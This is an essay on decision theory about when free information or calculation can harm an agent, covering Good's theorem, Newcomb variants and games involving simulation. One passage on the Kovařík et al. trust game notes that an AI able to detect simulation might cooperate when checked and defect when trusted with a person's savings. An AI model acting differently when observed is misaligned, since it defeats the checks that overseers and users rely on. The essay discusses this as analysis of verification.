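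In his reply to Savage, Ian Hacking allowed a statement to be possible for someone until she learned otherwise, which suggests such an account. A case is *personally possible* for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by observation or reasoning. Suppose a student is checking whether the formula ((*p* → *q*) → *p*) → *p* is true in every row of its truth table. Before she starts, the formula could, for all she knows, be false in any of the four rows. Each row she completes removes one of these possibilities, and after the fourth she is certain that the formula is true in every row. On this account, deduction and observation have the same effect, because both rule out cases.

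This account also changes the standard of coherence. An agent is irrational if some alternative would be better in every case she has not ruled out. She is not irrational by this standard if she loses to a bookie who has secretly computed the digit, because his bets don't lose her money in every such case.

Each open case must also specify what each act would pay. If the digit is odd, the bet loses 10, and the agent must not then infer from the hidden contradiction, as Bloom and Demski's bettor did, that she wins a billion. The impossible states of Halpern and colleagues meet this requirement because the theorist writes the payoffs into the model.

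### Lipman's impossible worlds

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, derives the impossible cases from the agent's choices, so the selection need not be arbitrary. In his main example, she chooses between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not a 1, standard theory predicts that any rational person who prefers more money takes the box, since its contents follow from what she knows. If she takes the $100 instead, Lipman infers that she considers it possible that the box is empty, and he adds a world in which it is.

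An agent who thought each digit equally likely would value the box at $180 and take it. If she computed the digit first, she would get $200 nine times in ten and $100 otherwise, which averages $190, so a free computation would be worth $10 to her.

Lipman begins with the consistent worlds and the agent's preferences after she receives different pieces of information. Two pieces of information are logically equivalent if they are true in the same consistent worlds. If she would choose differently after hearing one than after hearing the other, she has missed the equivalence, and Lipman adds an impossible world in which one is true and the other is not. He proves that under fairly weak conditions one can describe her as maximizing expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds.

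Lipman objects to the obvious alternative of starting with every impossible world and applying Savage's theory to all of them, because a limited reasoner would then have to compare far more options than an ideal one. She would also need sensible preferences given absurd information. For example, she would need to know what she would choose if she learned that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

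Lipman's conditions exclude some realistic reasoners. Suppose an agent has time for only one step of reasoning. She can work out *B* when told *A*, and *C* when told *B*, but not *C* when told *A*. Lipman's theory can't represent her, because it requires that if *A* is at least as informative to her as *B*, and *B* at least as informative as *C*, then *A* is at least as informative as *C*. The extra worlds also need not represent logical doubts, since Lipman shows that they can accommodate agents who recognize every logical equivalence but violate one of Savage's axioms of choice.

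Good's theorem requires more of an agent than Lipman does. Lipman assumes that the theorist knows how the agent would respond to each piece of information, but not that the agent knows this. He also considers only her responses to consistent information. To value a computation as Good does, she has to predict what she would do after each answer she thinks possible, including answers that arithmetic rules out. This is easy for a bet on parity, but harder when she is wondering what she would do if a proof overturned half of what she believes about a subject.

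### Treating an implication as a fact to learn

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber treated "*A* implies *B*" as a separate statement with its own probability. The agent may be unsure whether the implication holds, but if she accepts both it and *A*, she has to accept *B*. She can then learn that an implication holds just as she learns that it is raining.

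Garber wanted to explain how a theory can gain support from evidence that scientists already have. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein found that general relativity implies the extra shift. Only the implication was new, and learning it could not have made a coherent agent more confident in the theory.

Good's proof applies directly to Garber's agent, because "the implication holds" and "the implication does not hold" are both possible in Garber's model. But the model leaves part of the original problem unsolved. The agent still knows every truth of elementary logic, such as the student's formula, and is uncertain only about the implications that Garber treats as separate statements.

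### What the proof still needs

Whichever account of deduction one prefers, the proof depends on several further conditions.

- Learning changes neither the available acts nor the value of their outcomes. It costs nothing, and the agent doesn't mind knowing the answer.
- She will learn exactly one of the results and will notice which. If she searches for a proof, failing to find one has to count as a result.
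- Her choices are not themselves evidence about the facts that determine the payoffs.
- She maximizes expected utility both before and after learning, with the same utilities and a single set of probabilities.
- She is certain that her probabilities after learning *r* will equal her present probabilities given *r*.

She need not become certain of any answer. After a long calculation, she may be only 90% sure that the digit is even. Under a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, she should then average her opinions, giving 90% weight to those she holds on the assumption that the digit is even and 10% to those she holds on the assumption that it is odd. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that Good's result also holds for agents who update this way.

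The notation makes the last condition easy to overlook. Hacking pointed out that the probability of *h* given *e* is a quotient of two of the agent's present probabilities, and the laws of probability do not imply that she will adopt it as her probability for *h* once she learns *e*. Ramsey had observed that learning something might alter a person's whole system of beliefs for psychological reasons. Neth stresses that the proof requires the agent to be certain that she will update correctly. It doesn't apply to someone who always updates correctly but isn't certain that she will.

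### Distrust of one's own reasoning

Suppose the agent has to compute the digit herself, still at no cost, and her derivation gives the wrong parity with probability *q*. She knows this now, but she expects that once she has an answer she will believe it completely. The derivation leads her to accept the bet in two kinds of case. With probability ½(1 − *q*) the digit is even, she finds that it is even, and she gains 6. With probability ½*q* the digit is odd, she wrongly finds that it is even, and she loses 10. In all other cases she declines. Computing is therefore worth

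½(1 − *q*) × 6 − ½*q* × 10 = 3 − 8*q*.

Once *q* exceeds 3/8, this is negative, and she should decline the bet without computing the digit.

The possibility of error alone does not produce this result, because an agent who remembers how unreliable her derivation is can discount the answer, or bet against it if it is wrong often enough. The table compares the two agents.

| Error rate *q* | Value if she believes the answer completely | Value if she allows for error |
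|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.375 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | −3.0 | 1.0 |

Good's theorem implies that the value of free information never falls below zero for the agent who allows for error. The other agent loses because she expects to trust her answer more than she now thinks she should.

An error rate of 3/8 is implausibly high for arithmetic, but the threshold depends on the stakes. If the bet would win 6 or lose 594, any error rate above 1% would be enough to justify not deriving. Distrust is therefore a strong reason not to derive when acting on the conclusion would gain little if the agent is right and be disastrous if she is wrong.

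Neth considers only true information, which an agent may still misjudge. In his example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. She can bet $1 on either side at even odds, make a risky bet that wins $2 or loses $10, or not bet. Seeing the first toss for free would justify a probability of two thirds that the second toss will match it. The $1 bet on a match would then be worth $1/3, and the risky one −$2. But she thinks that with probability ε she will overreact and choose the risky bet. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth ⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε, which is negative if ε exceeds 1/7. In Neth's version, the overreaction makes her 90% confident of a match. At 90% the two bets look equally good, so the example needs a slightly higher figure, such as 95%.

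He also proves that if an agent gives any positive probability to updating incorrectly, there is some choice before which she should refuse free information. The proof constructs a bet whose break-even point lies between the right probability and the wrong one. Suppose a piece of evidence justifies a probability of 60%, but she may react to it with 65%. A bet that gains 38 or loses 62 has an expected value of −2 at 60% and +3 at 65%. If she might accept it after seeing the evidence, she does better not to look. The result assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best. A mathematician whose hunches go beyond her evidence but tend to be right would violate this assumption, and could gain more from a calculation than she would by updating correctly.

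This theorem shows that there is always some harmful choice, but not that an agent is likely to face it. Ann, for example, should still look at the first toss if her chance of overreacting is below 1/7. The theorem does matter for arguments that assume free information is never harmful. According to Neth, a model discussed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in which AI agents always defer to humans, relies on this assumption.

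Neth argues that Ann's distrust is a rational reason not to derive, rather than a symptom of a defective agent. She may have seen her friends overreact to similar evidence and have no reason to think she is different. It would be a mistake to ignore this, and she can foresee that she may reason badly without reasoning badly now. Good (1974) recognized that his theorem does not apply when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing, and Ann is in a similar position towards her future self.

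Even if she is rational, she may have a better option than staying ignorant. Suppose her derivation is wrong 40% of the time. If she does it once and believes the answer, her expected payoff is −0.2. But since thinking is free, she could do it twice and accept the bet only if both attempts give "even". If the errors are independent, she gains 6 with probability 0.18 and loses 10 with probability 0.08, for an expected payoff of 0.28. Repeating the derivation doesn't help if the errors come from a misunderstanding that she would repeat.

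A more serious difficulty is that she has to judge her future reasoning by her present opinions, which may themselves be mistaken. Someone who expects an argument to change her mind about a cherished belief can always say it would mislead her. If the argument is sound, refusing to work through it leaves her with a false belief. She has a better reason to refuse if her estimate of *q* comes from her record on similar problems rather than from her dislike of the conclusion.

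### Weak self-control

An agent may also trust her later beliefs but distrust her later preferences. Suppose a product would give her a pleasure worth 4 now and harm her later. She could work out from published figures whether the harm is 5 or 15, which she considers equally likely. When she plans ahead, she weighs pleasure and harm equally, and by that standard she should abstain in both cases. When she is tempted, however, she counts later harm at only half its value.

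If she does not do the calculation, she expects a harm of 10. This counts as 5 when she is tempted, which is more than the pleasure, so she abstains. If she does the calculation and finds the harm is 5, it counts as only 2.5 and she gives in, which is a loss of 1 by the standard she uses when planning. If she finds it is 15, it counts as 7.5 and she abstains. The free calculation is therefore worth −0.5. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000) found that such a consumer may choose to stop learning about a harm even though learning is free.

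This is a good reason for her not to derive the figure, but she has it only because her self-control is weak, a fault she would prefer to remove. If she could lock the product away, she could safely do the calculation. Her reason also depends on the possible answers. If the harm were either 1 or 19, finding out would be worth 1.5, because she would be right to indulge when it was 1. So weak self-control does not justify always staying ignorant about temptations. She needs to know beforehand that the answer might fall in the range, here between 4 and 8, where she would indulge but shouldn't.

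The argument also assumes that a person's preferences when she plans should take priority over her preferences when she is tempted. Someone could deny that the earlier preferences have any special authority, and say that the earlier self is manipulating the later one by keeping her uninformed. Most people would reply that the tempted person will herself regret the choice afterwards, but this is a claim about her psychology and may not be true of everyone.

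### Aversion to risk

Some decision theorists reject expected utility. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends a rule that lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, multiplying each by a function of its probability rather than the probability itself. If the function squares the probability, a gamble that pays 10 with probability one half and otherwise nothing is worth 2.5, compared with 5 under expected utility.

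An agent who follows this rule may refuse a free computation although she is certain that she will update correctly. Suppose she can bet that a number is composite, and will gain 10 if it is and lose 10 if it is prime. She is 90% sure that it is composite. A free check for small factors has a 75% chance of proving her right. If it finds no factor, her probability falls to 60%. (These are roughly the proportions for a number near 22,000 checked for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5.)

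If she bets at once, the bet is worth −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2. If she runs the check and it finds no factor, the bet is worth −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8, so she will decline it. Running the check therefore gives her a 75% chance of 10 and otherwise 0, which is worth 0.75² × 10 = 5.625. She does better by her own rule if she bets without checking. An agent who maximizes expected utility would accept the bet whatever the check found, so running it would neither help nor harm her.

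Aversion to risk can justify refusing a partial derivation, but not refusing one that removes all the uncertainty relevant to the agent's choice. If she could find out for certain whether the number is composite, she would win 10 whenever it was and lose nothing otherwise, which is worth 8.1.

Many decision theorists regard the refusal as evidence against the rule. Neth reports that Buchak herself considers it a serious drawback. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, by contrast, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) consider this kind of risk-avoidance widespread and intuitively rational. They conclude that if it is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from an epistemic point of view. Neth adds that defenders of expected utility can't easily object to the refusal, because their own theory sometimes requires an agent to refuse free information.

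His reply answers critics who rely on the principle that free information is never harmful, but it does not fully answer a complaint about consistency. Ann refuses information because she fears departing from her own standards, whereas Buchak's agent refuses it because she expects to apply hers correctly and still choose something she now considers a mistake. Before the check, her best plan is to bet whatever it shows, but after an unfavourable result, her best choice under the same rule is not to bet. If a rational plan should remain acceptable to the person who carries it out, this counts against the rule. A defender can reply that the agent's attitude to risk has not changed and that she faces different risks after the check.

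### Imprecise probabilities

An agent may have no exact probability for a statement. It seems reasonable to assign probability one half to the claim that a remote digit is even, but someone asked about an obscure conjecture might be able to say only that its probability is between 10% and 90%. Some philosophers represent her opinion by the whole range. She then needs a rule for choosing between acts, and a cautious one is to judge each act by its lowest expected utility in the range.

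Suppose someone's probability for an unsettled conjecture ranges from 10% to 90%, and she judges a bet by its lowest expected value. A fair coin has landed out of her sight, and she can take a bet that gains 12 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The bet is worth 1, so she would accept it. Somebody who has seen the coin and settled the conjecture offers to tell her whether "the coin shows heads" and "the conjecture is true" have the same truth value. If they do, heads is as probable as the conjecture, so its probability now ranges from 10% to 90%. At 10%, the bet is worth 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.8, so she declines it. If they don't, heads is as probable as the conjecture's falsehood, which has the same range, so she also declines. She knows beforehand that either answer will make her give up a bet worth 1, so she would pay up to 1 not to hear it.

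In a 2008 discussion of such refusals, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld considered the principle that a theory of rational choice should never require or permit an agent to pay to avoid free data. The only theory they knew that met it was Bayesian decision theory with a single prior and some further technical conditions. If the principle is reasonable, it rules out imprecise probabilities and many other proposals. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele examine the same issue for agents with imprecise probabilities.

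The example counts more against the cautious rule than against imprecision. If the agent may instead choose any act that is best according to at least one probability in the range, she may still accept the bet after hearing the answer, since it is worth 9.8 if heads has a probability of 90%. The information no longer forces her to give up anything, although it doesn't guarantee that she will accept. Assigning the conjecture a precise probability would avoid the problem only if her evidence supported that number.

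The answer gives her no reason to think tails more likely than heads, so even under the cautious rule it seems odd to say that the answer has harmed her. If she could commit to accepting the bet whatever she heard, she could listen safely. Her refusal to listen shows that she expects the rule to lead her to a worse choice after she hears the answer than before.

### Acts that are evidence

The remaining condition is that the agent's choices provide no evidence about the facts that determine the payoffs, and Newcomb's problem violates it. Suppose an agent who follows evidential decision theory may look inside the closed box for free before choosing. Once she has looked, her choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so she will take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

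Suppose the predictor foresees this and is also right 99% of the time about people who look. The agent then expects only $11,000 if she looks, but $990,000 if she doesn't, because without looking she will take one box. By her own theory, she should be willing to pay a lot not to see inside.

Causal decision theorists consider this a defect in evidential decision theory. The money is already in the box or not, and looking cannot change that. The agent also knows that she would want both boxes whatever she saw. It seems perverse to avoid a fact because it would lead her to take the better act, when she already knows which act that is. Evidential decision theorists answer that people who refuse to look usually leave with a million dollars, while people who look usually leave with a thousand. They see no reason to call those who refuse irrational when the results differ so predictably.

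Causal decision theory doesn't restore Good's theorem in every case either. Neth reports that Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) and Maher (1990) found failures under both theories when acts and states are not independent. In the Newcomb case, though, causal decision theorists can safely look, since they were going to take both boxes anyway. The evidential agent could also safely look if she could commit beforehand to taking one box whatever she saw, and if the predictor took her commitment into account. She would then sometimes have to turn down the $1,000 even though she could see that the other box was empty.

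## How working out another player's move can lose a game

Good's theorem assumes that learning something leaves the rest of an agent's situation unchanged. This is often false when other people are involved. If they know that she has looked at the evidence, or expect her to work something out, they may act differently, and their response can harm her more than choosing with better information helps her.

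### Publicly refusing to look

Taneva and Wiseman (2022), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, describe two companies bidding to supply a government agency with an internet connection. The agency needs one of two equally likely technical solutions, and it publishes a report that lets a bidder work out which one it needs. Before the auction, the small company can invest in the technology for one solution or not invest. The large company only chooses between a high bid and a low one. The table gives the small company's payoff and then the large company's.

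| Small company | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in the right technology | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in the wrong technology | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If both companies read the report, the small one should invest in the right technology whatever the large one bids. Doing so gets it 1 rather than 0 if the large company bids low, and 3 rather than 2 otherwise. The large company foresees this and bids low, so each gets 1.

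Suppose the small company visibly leaves the report unread. Investing without reading it is worth 1.5 on average if the large company bids high and −0.5 if it bids low. Not investing is worth 2 against a high bid and 0 against a low one, so the small company does not invest. The large company then does best by bidding high, and each company gets 2. The report is free and would help the small company choose, but reading it halves the small company's payoff.

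The refusal works only if the rival can see it and the small company cannot reverse it. If the small company could read the report in secret, it would gain from reading it whichever bid its rival made. The large company would assume that the small company had read the report, and so would bid low. Taneva and Wiseman therefore assume that each player's decision to look or not is public and irrevocable. Without that assumption, a player would never do worse by looking.

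The small company could also read the report and still get 2 if it could sign a binding contract not to invest. Staying ignorant has the same effect as the contract because it removes the company's reason to invest, and the rival knows this.

Economists have found similar effects elsewhere. A supplier may be reluctant to invest to serve one powerful customer, because a customer who knew the supplier's costs could bargain away all the profit. If the customer publicly commits to not learning the costs, the supplier can expect to keep some of the profit and has a reason to invest. Taneva and Wiseman also cite Thomas Schelling, who discussed in 1956 how avoiding information can strengthen a bargaining position, and in 1960 considered players who refuse to find out what an opponent has already done. A player who moves first can often force the other player to adapt, but cannot rely on this if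 she knows the other player cannot see the move.

### A number game

The same thing can happen when an agent gets its information by reasoning alone. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates this with a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a program that can simulate him completely.

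A player who knows that her opponent has written *n* does best to write 10 − *n*, for any *n* below 10. The human knows that the program will predict his number and respond in this way. If he writes 5 it will write 5, and if he writes 9 it will write 1. He should not write 10, because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. So he writes 9 and receives $9, and the program receives $1. He only has to know that the program predicts accurately and acts in its own interest, and does not have to simulate it in return.

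Without prediction, any pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is stable, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only their own number. The natural guess is that the players would split the money equally. If so, the program gets $4 less because it can simulate the other player. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm the agent that has it.

A participant in the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the human would do equally well if he showed his number to the other player and left the room. Although the players write simultaneously, the program predicts the human's move, so it is in the position of someone who moves second. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight gains a similar advantage.

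The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. The same discussion includes a smaller version of the game in which the numbers run from 0 to 3, and the real choice is between writing 1 and writing 2. Writing 1 is sure to pay $1, because the opponent will not write 3. Writing 2 pays $2 if the opponent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing otherwise. If the opponent foresees it with probability *p*, writing 2 pays 2*p* dollars on average, which is more than $1 when *p* is above one half. Suppose that in the original game the program writes 5 whenever its prediction fails. Writing 9 then pays the human 9*p* dollars on average, while writing 5 pays a certain $5, so he should write 9 if the program is right more than about 56% of the time.

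### Agent Simulates Predictor

"Agent Simulates Predictor", a problem credited to Gary Drescher, applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, the predictor understands the agent better than the agent understands her. Here, the agent is a program with more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the whole program, but she can reason about its design and work out in outline what it will do. The agent can run her entire procedure and find out what she has predicted. It then reasons as follows.

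1. It runs the predictor's procedure and obtains her prediction, which it treats as a fixed fact.
2. If she has predicted that it will take one box, the closed box contains $1,000,000. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so it should take both.
3. If she has predicted that it will take both boxes, the closed box is empty. Taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing, so again it should take both.

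The predictor can follow steps 2 and 3 without doing the calculation in step 1. She sees that the agent will take both boxes whatever it finds, so she leaves the closed box empty. The agent works out that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000. A less thorough agent that trusts the predictor to foresee its choice, and does not work out what she has predicted, takes only the closed box. She foresees that too and puts $1,000,000 in the box, so this agent gets $1,000,000.

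The blog post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* proves two results about agents of this kind. Each agent searches for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The agent and the predictor use different axioms. One uses Peano Arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano Arithmetic proves is true.

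In the case that goes well, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano Arithmetic, while the agent searches only ZFC proofs up to some length. The agent can't follow her whole search, but it can prove that she will find a proof that it takes one box if and only if it does so. It therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and the box is full.

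The agent does badly when the roles are reversed. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length, and the agent searches all the proofs in Peano Arithmetic, so it can reproduce her entire search. It proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 if she has predicted one box and $1,000 if she has predicted both. It takes both in either case, and she proves that it will, so it gets $1,000.

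These results do not show that computing power alone causes the failure, because only the successful agent can prove that the predictor is reliable. A commenter on the post says one could argue that the unsuccessful agent is right to take both boxes, since its axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are even consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would lead to nothing but cannot prove that it would lead to $1,000,000.

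Both agents follow a version of updateless decision theory, which recommends choosing a policy before making any observations. This solves many problems in which others predict an agent's choices, but it doesn't help the second agent here, which still treats what it has computed as a settled fact.

### Whether the knowledge is at fault

In the number game, suppose the program is committed to writing 5 whatever its simulation shows, and the human knows this. He gets what he writes if it is at most 5 and nothing if it is more, so he writes 5. The program also gets $5. It loses nothing by simulating him, because the result doesn't affect what he expects it to write.

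The program can even make some use of what it learns, as long as it doesn't write less than 5 when the human writes more than 5. Suppose its policy is "write 5 if the human writes 5 or more, and otherwise write 10 minus his number". The human still does best to write 5. If he mistakenly writes 3, the program writes 7 and gets $2 more than if it had always written 5.

The commitment is risky because a human who doubts it, or has never heard of it, may write 9 anyway, and the program then gets nothing instead of $1. The program can reduce this loss by sometimes giving way. If everyone knows it gives way to a 9 half the time, writing 9 earns the human only $4.50 on average, so the human still prefers to write 5. A program could instead commit to writing 9, which would leave the human with $1, but two players who both did so would get nothing.

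A suitable commitment also works in Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the agent commits to taking only the closed box, whatever its simulation shows. The predictor can work this out, so she fills the closed box. The agent then runs her procedure, learns the box is full, and still leaves the $1,000 in the other box. It gets $1,000,000, although it knows as much as the agent that got $1,000.

This is possible because the predictor responds only to what she expects the agent to do. *Decision Theories*, an introduction to the subject, gives a similar reason for regarding Newcomb's problem as fair. The result depends on which action the predictor expects, not on how the agent comes to choose it. If she instead filled the closed box only for agents that had not simulated her, a commitment to take one box would not help, and an agent would have to avoid simulating her.

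Demski and Garrabrant make a related point about predictors who reveal their predictions. If an agent would act as predicted after hearing either of two predictions, the predictor can control what the agent does by choosing which prediction to announce. But the agent can limit the predictor's options by choosing how it would respond to each announcement. If it would do the opposite of whatever the predictor announced, the predictor could not announce an accurate prediction.

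Some dispute that the agent in Drescher's problem responds badly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He gives the causal decision theorist's reason for taking both, and grants that people who take only one usually end up much richer. An agent that has simulated the predictor is in much the same position as someone who can see into the boxes. On the causal decision theorist's view, the agent chooses correctly, but its situation rewards irrational people.

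Schwarz criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent that has it. The two sides disagree about how the agent should choose once it knows what is in the box, but they disagree less about what it should do beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein note that even causal decision theory recommends committing if the agent can do so before the predictor examines it. So whichever side is right about the later choice, changing the agent's response would remove the loss even if the agent kept its knowledge.

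An agent that cannot commit itself has a good reason not to simulate its rival. In the number game, a program that always gives its best response would get $4 more if the human could see that it was unable to predict him and the two then split the money equally. This may be hard to arrange, because a rival can see that a report is still sealed but cannot easily see that someone has not thought about a question. If the human still expects the program to simulate him, he will write 9, and the program will lose even the $1 it would have got by simulating him and writing 1.

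### When simulation makes cooperation possible

Predicting a partner can also help both players. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including her $100,000. If she declines, neither gains anything. Without some way to check the AI, she expects it to defect, so she declines.

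Now suppose the company gives her enough of the AI's source code to simulate it, and the simulation costs $7,000. She can trust the AI if the simulation shows that it will cooperate, and walk away if it will not. Even so, the AI would not always cooperate. If it did, Alice could save the $7,000 by trusting it without a simulation, and the company would again be tempted to make it defect.

The players can settle on mixed strategies. In thousands of dollars, if the AI defects with probability *d*, blind trust is worth 25 − 125*d* to Alice and simulating is worth 18 − 25*d*. She is indifferent between them when *d* is 7%. The company gets 25 if its AI cooperates. If the AI defects, the company gets 150 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it. The company is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise.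 Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

A lower price for simulation would make the AI more reliable but would not lead Alice to simulate more often. If a simulation cost $1,000, the AI would defect 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750 on average, but she would still simulate five times in six, the rate that keeps the company indifferent. The original outcome also remains possible, because if Alice is convinced that the AI will defect, she has no reason to pay for a simulation and walks away.

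The example works only if the AI cannot behave differently in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues assume that it either does not learn whether Alice has simulated it or cannot react if it does. An AI that could tell the difference might cooperate when she simulated it and defect when she trusted it with her savings.

### Which games reward the simulator

Simulating the other player helps Alice in the trust game but hurts the program in the number game, although both give their best response to what they learn. In both games, easy and accurate simulation in effect makes the simulated player move first, in full view of the simulator. The results differ because the company benefits most from showing Alice that its AI will cooperate, which is also good for her, while the human benefits most from showing the program a 9.

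Kovařík and colleagues generalise this. They define a *generalised trust game* as one in which letting the simulated player visibly commit to an action first would leave both players strictly better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. They prove that, except in special cases where payoffs happen to coincide, simulation gives such games an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided the payoff lost to simulating is small enough.

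They also give a small game in which the simulator would prefer not to be able to simulate. The table lists the simulator's payoff first and her partner's second.

| Simulator | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the partner plays left, because this is better for him whatever the simulator does. She plays down and gets 2, and he gets 1. If simulating him doesn't reduce her payoff and he expects her to do it, he can play right. Her best reply is to play up, so she gets 1 and he gets 2. As in the number game, she does worse because he can count on her to adapt to his move.

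In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the player who simulates the other can benefit from the simulation. Someone who can predict every move in rock-paper-scissors wins every time, and her opponent gains nothing from knowing that she will respond to his move. In the number game, by contrast, the human has an advantage because both players want to avoid a total above 10.

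Simulation can also harm both players if one of them will cooperate only while some of her information is private. Suppose a seller has to spend $1 to attend a negotiation from which she and a buyer would each expect to gain $5. If the buyer can simulate her, he can find the lowest price she would accept and offer exactly that. She would then lose $1 by attending, so she stays home and neither of them gains anything.

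The simulated player changes her behaviour in these ways only if she expects to be simulated. If the human in the number game had never heard that his opponent could predict him, he would choose as he would against anyone else. The program could then simulate him safely, as Good's theorem would suggest.

How much a simulation reveals also matters. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a partner whose final action depends on a random source that the simulator cannot predict. In their version of the trust game, Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to find out how likely the robot is to cooperate, but not what it will do on this occasion.

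A robot that always cooperates is no longer Bob's best choice, because Alice would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob would gain more from it. For the same reason, he can keep lowering the probability until she is barely willing to trust the robot. If it cooperates with probability *p*, her expected payoff from trusting it is 120*p* − 100, so Bob can go down to about 83%. At that point she gains almost nothing from trusting it, which doesn't make up for the 2 she would lose by simulating, so she doesn't simulate. If she won't simulate, Bob prefers a robot that always defects, and Alice walks away.

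Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose that under partial trust each player gains 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. Alice prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob does much better under full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate from falling below 88%. At that rate, full trust is worth almost 6 to Alice, which covers the cost of simulation. Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects, but if the cost of simulation is low enough, both players gain on average. The weaker form of simulation can also work better than the stronger one when the simulated player needs some privacy.

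Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the general results about simulation apply less widely because they assume that the simulator always makes her best response. In the trust game, doing so helps Alice, because the company has a reason to cooperate only if she will walk away from an AI that defects. If she promised to trust the AI whatever she found, simulating it would be pointless. In the game with the table above, by contrast, the simulator could work out her partner's move and still get her 2 if she visibly committed to playing down. He would then prefer left, which gives him 1, to right, which gives him nothing.

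## Bets on mathematical facts and reasons to leave them uncomputed

A player who commits herself before predicting her rival can make the prediction without losing her share of the winnings. But an agent often learns the relevant facts before she thinks of committing to anything, and some bargains are attractive only to people who don't yet know those facts. If such a bargain depends on a mathematical fact, she can lose the chance to make it just by doing the calculation.

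### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. The figures come from Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Someone who can reliably predict an agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays her $1,000, but only if he predicts she would have paid the $100 on heads.

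Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should bind herself to pay if she can do so before the toss, but she should refuse if she has not bound herself and the coin lands heads. An *updateless* agent pays even if she never bound herself, because she keeps following the policy that had the highest expected value under her earlier prior.

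The conflict arises even if the predictor is quite unreliable. Soto remarks that any prediction better than chance is enough, although his figures require slightly more. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever policy she follows, paying is worth 500*p* − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 500(1 − *p*), so paying is the better policy when *p* is above 55%.

According to Soto, theories that recommend refusing are dynamically unstable, because the agent's earlier and later selves work against each other. A commenter on his post objects that an agent can avoid this by planning around what she expects to do later, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. Because she knows she will refuse, she never plans to pay and so never abandons a plan. Another commenter answers that before the toss she would still turn herself into an agent who pays, if she could. This is a good reason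 to bind oneself in advance but a weaker reason to pay after heads, since someone who failed to bind herself can regret that and still keep her $100.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

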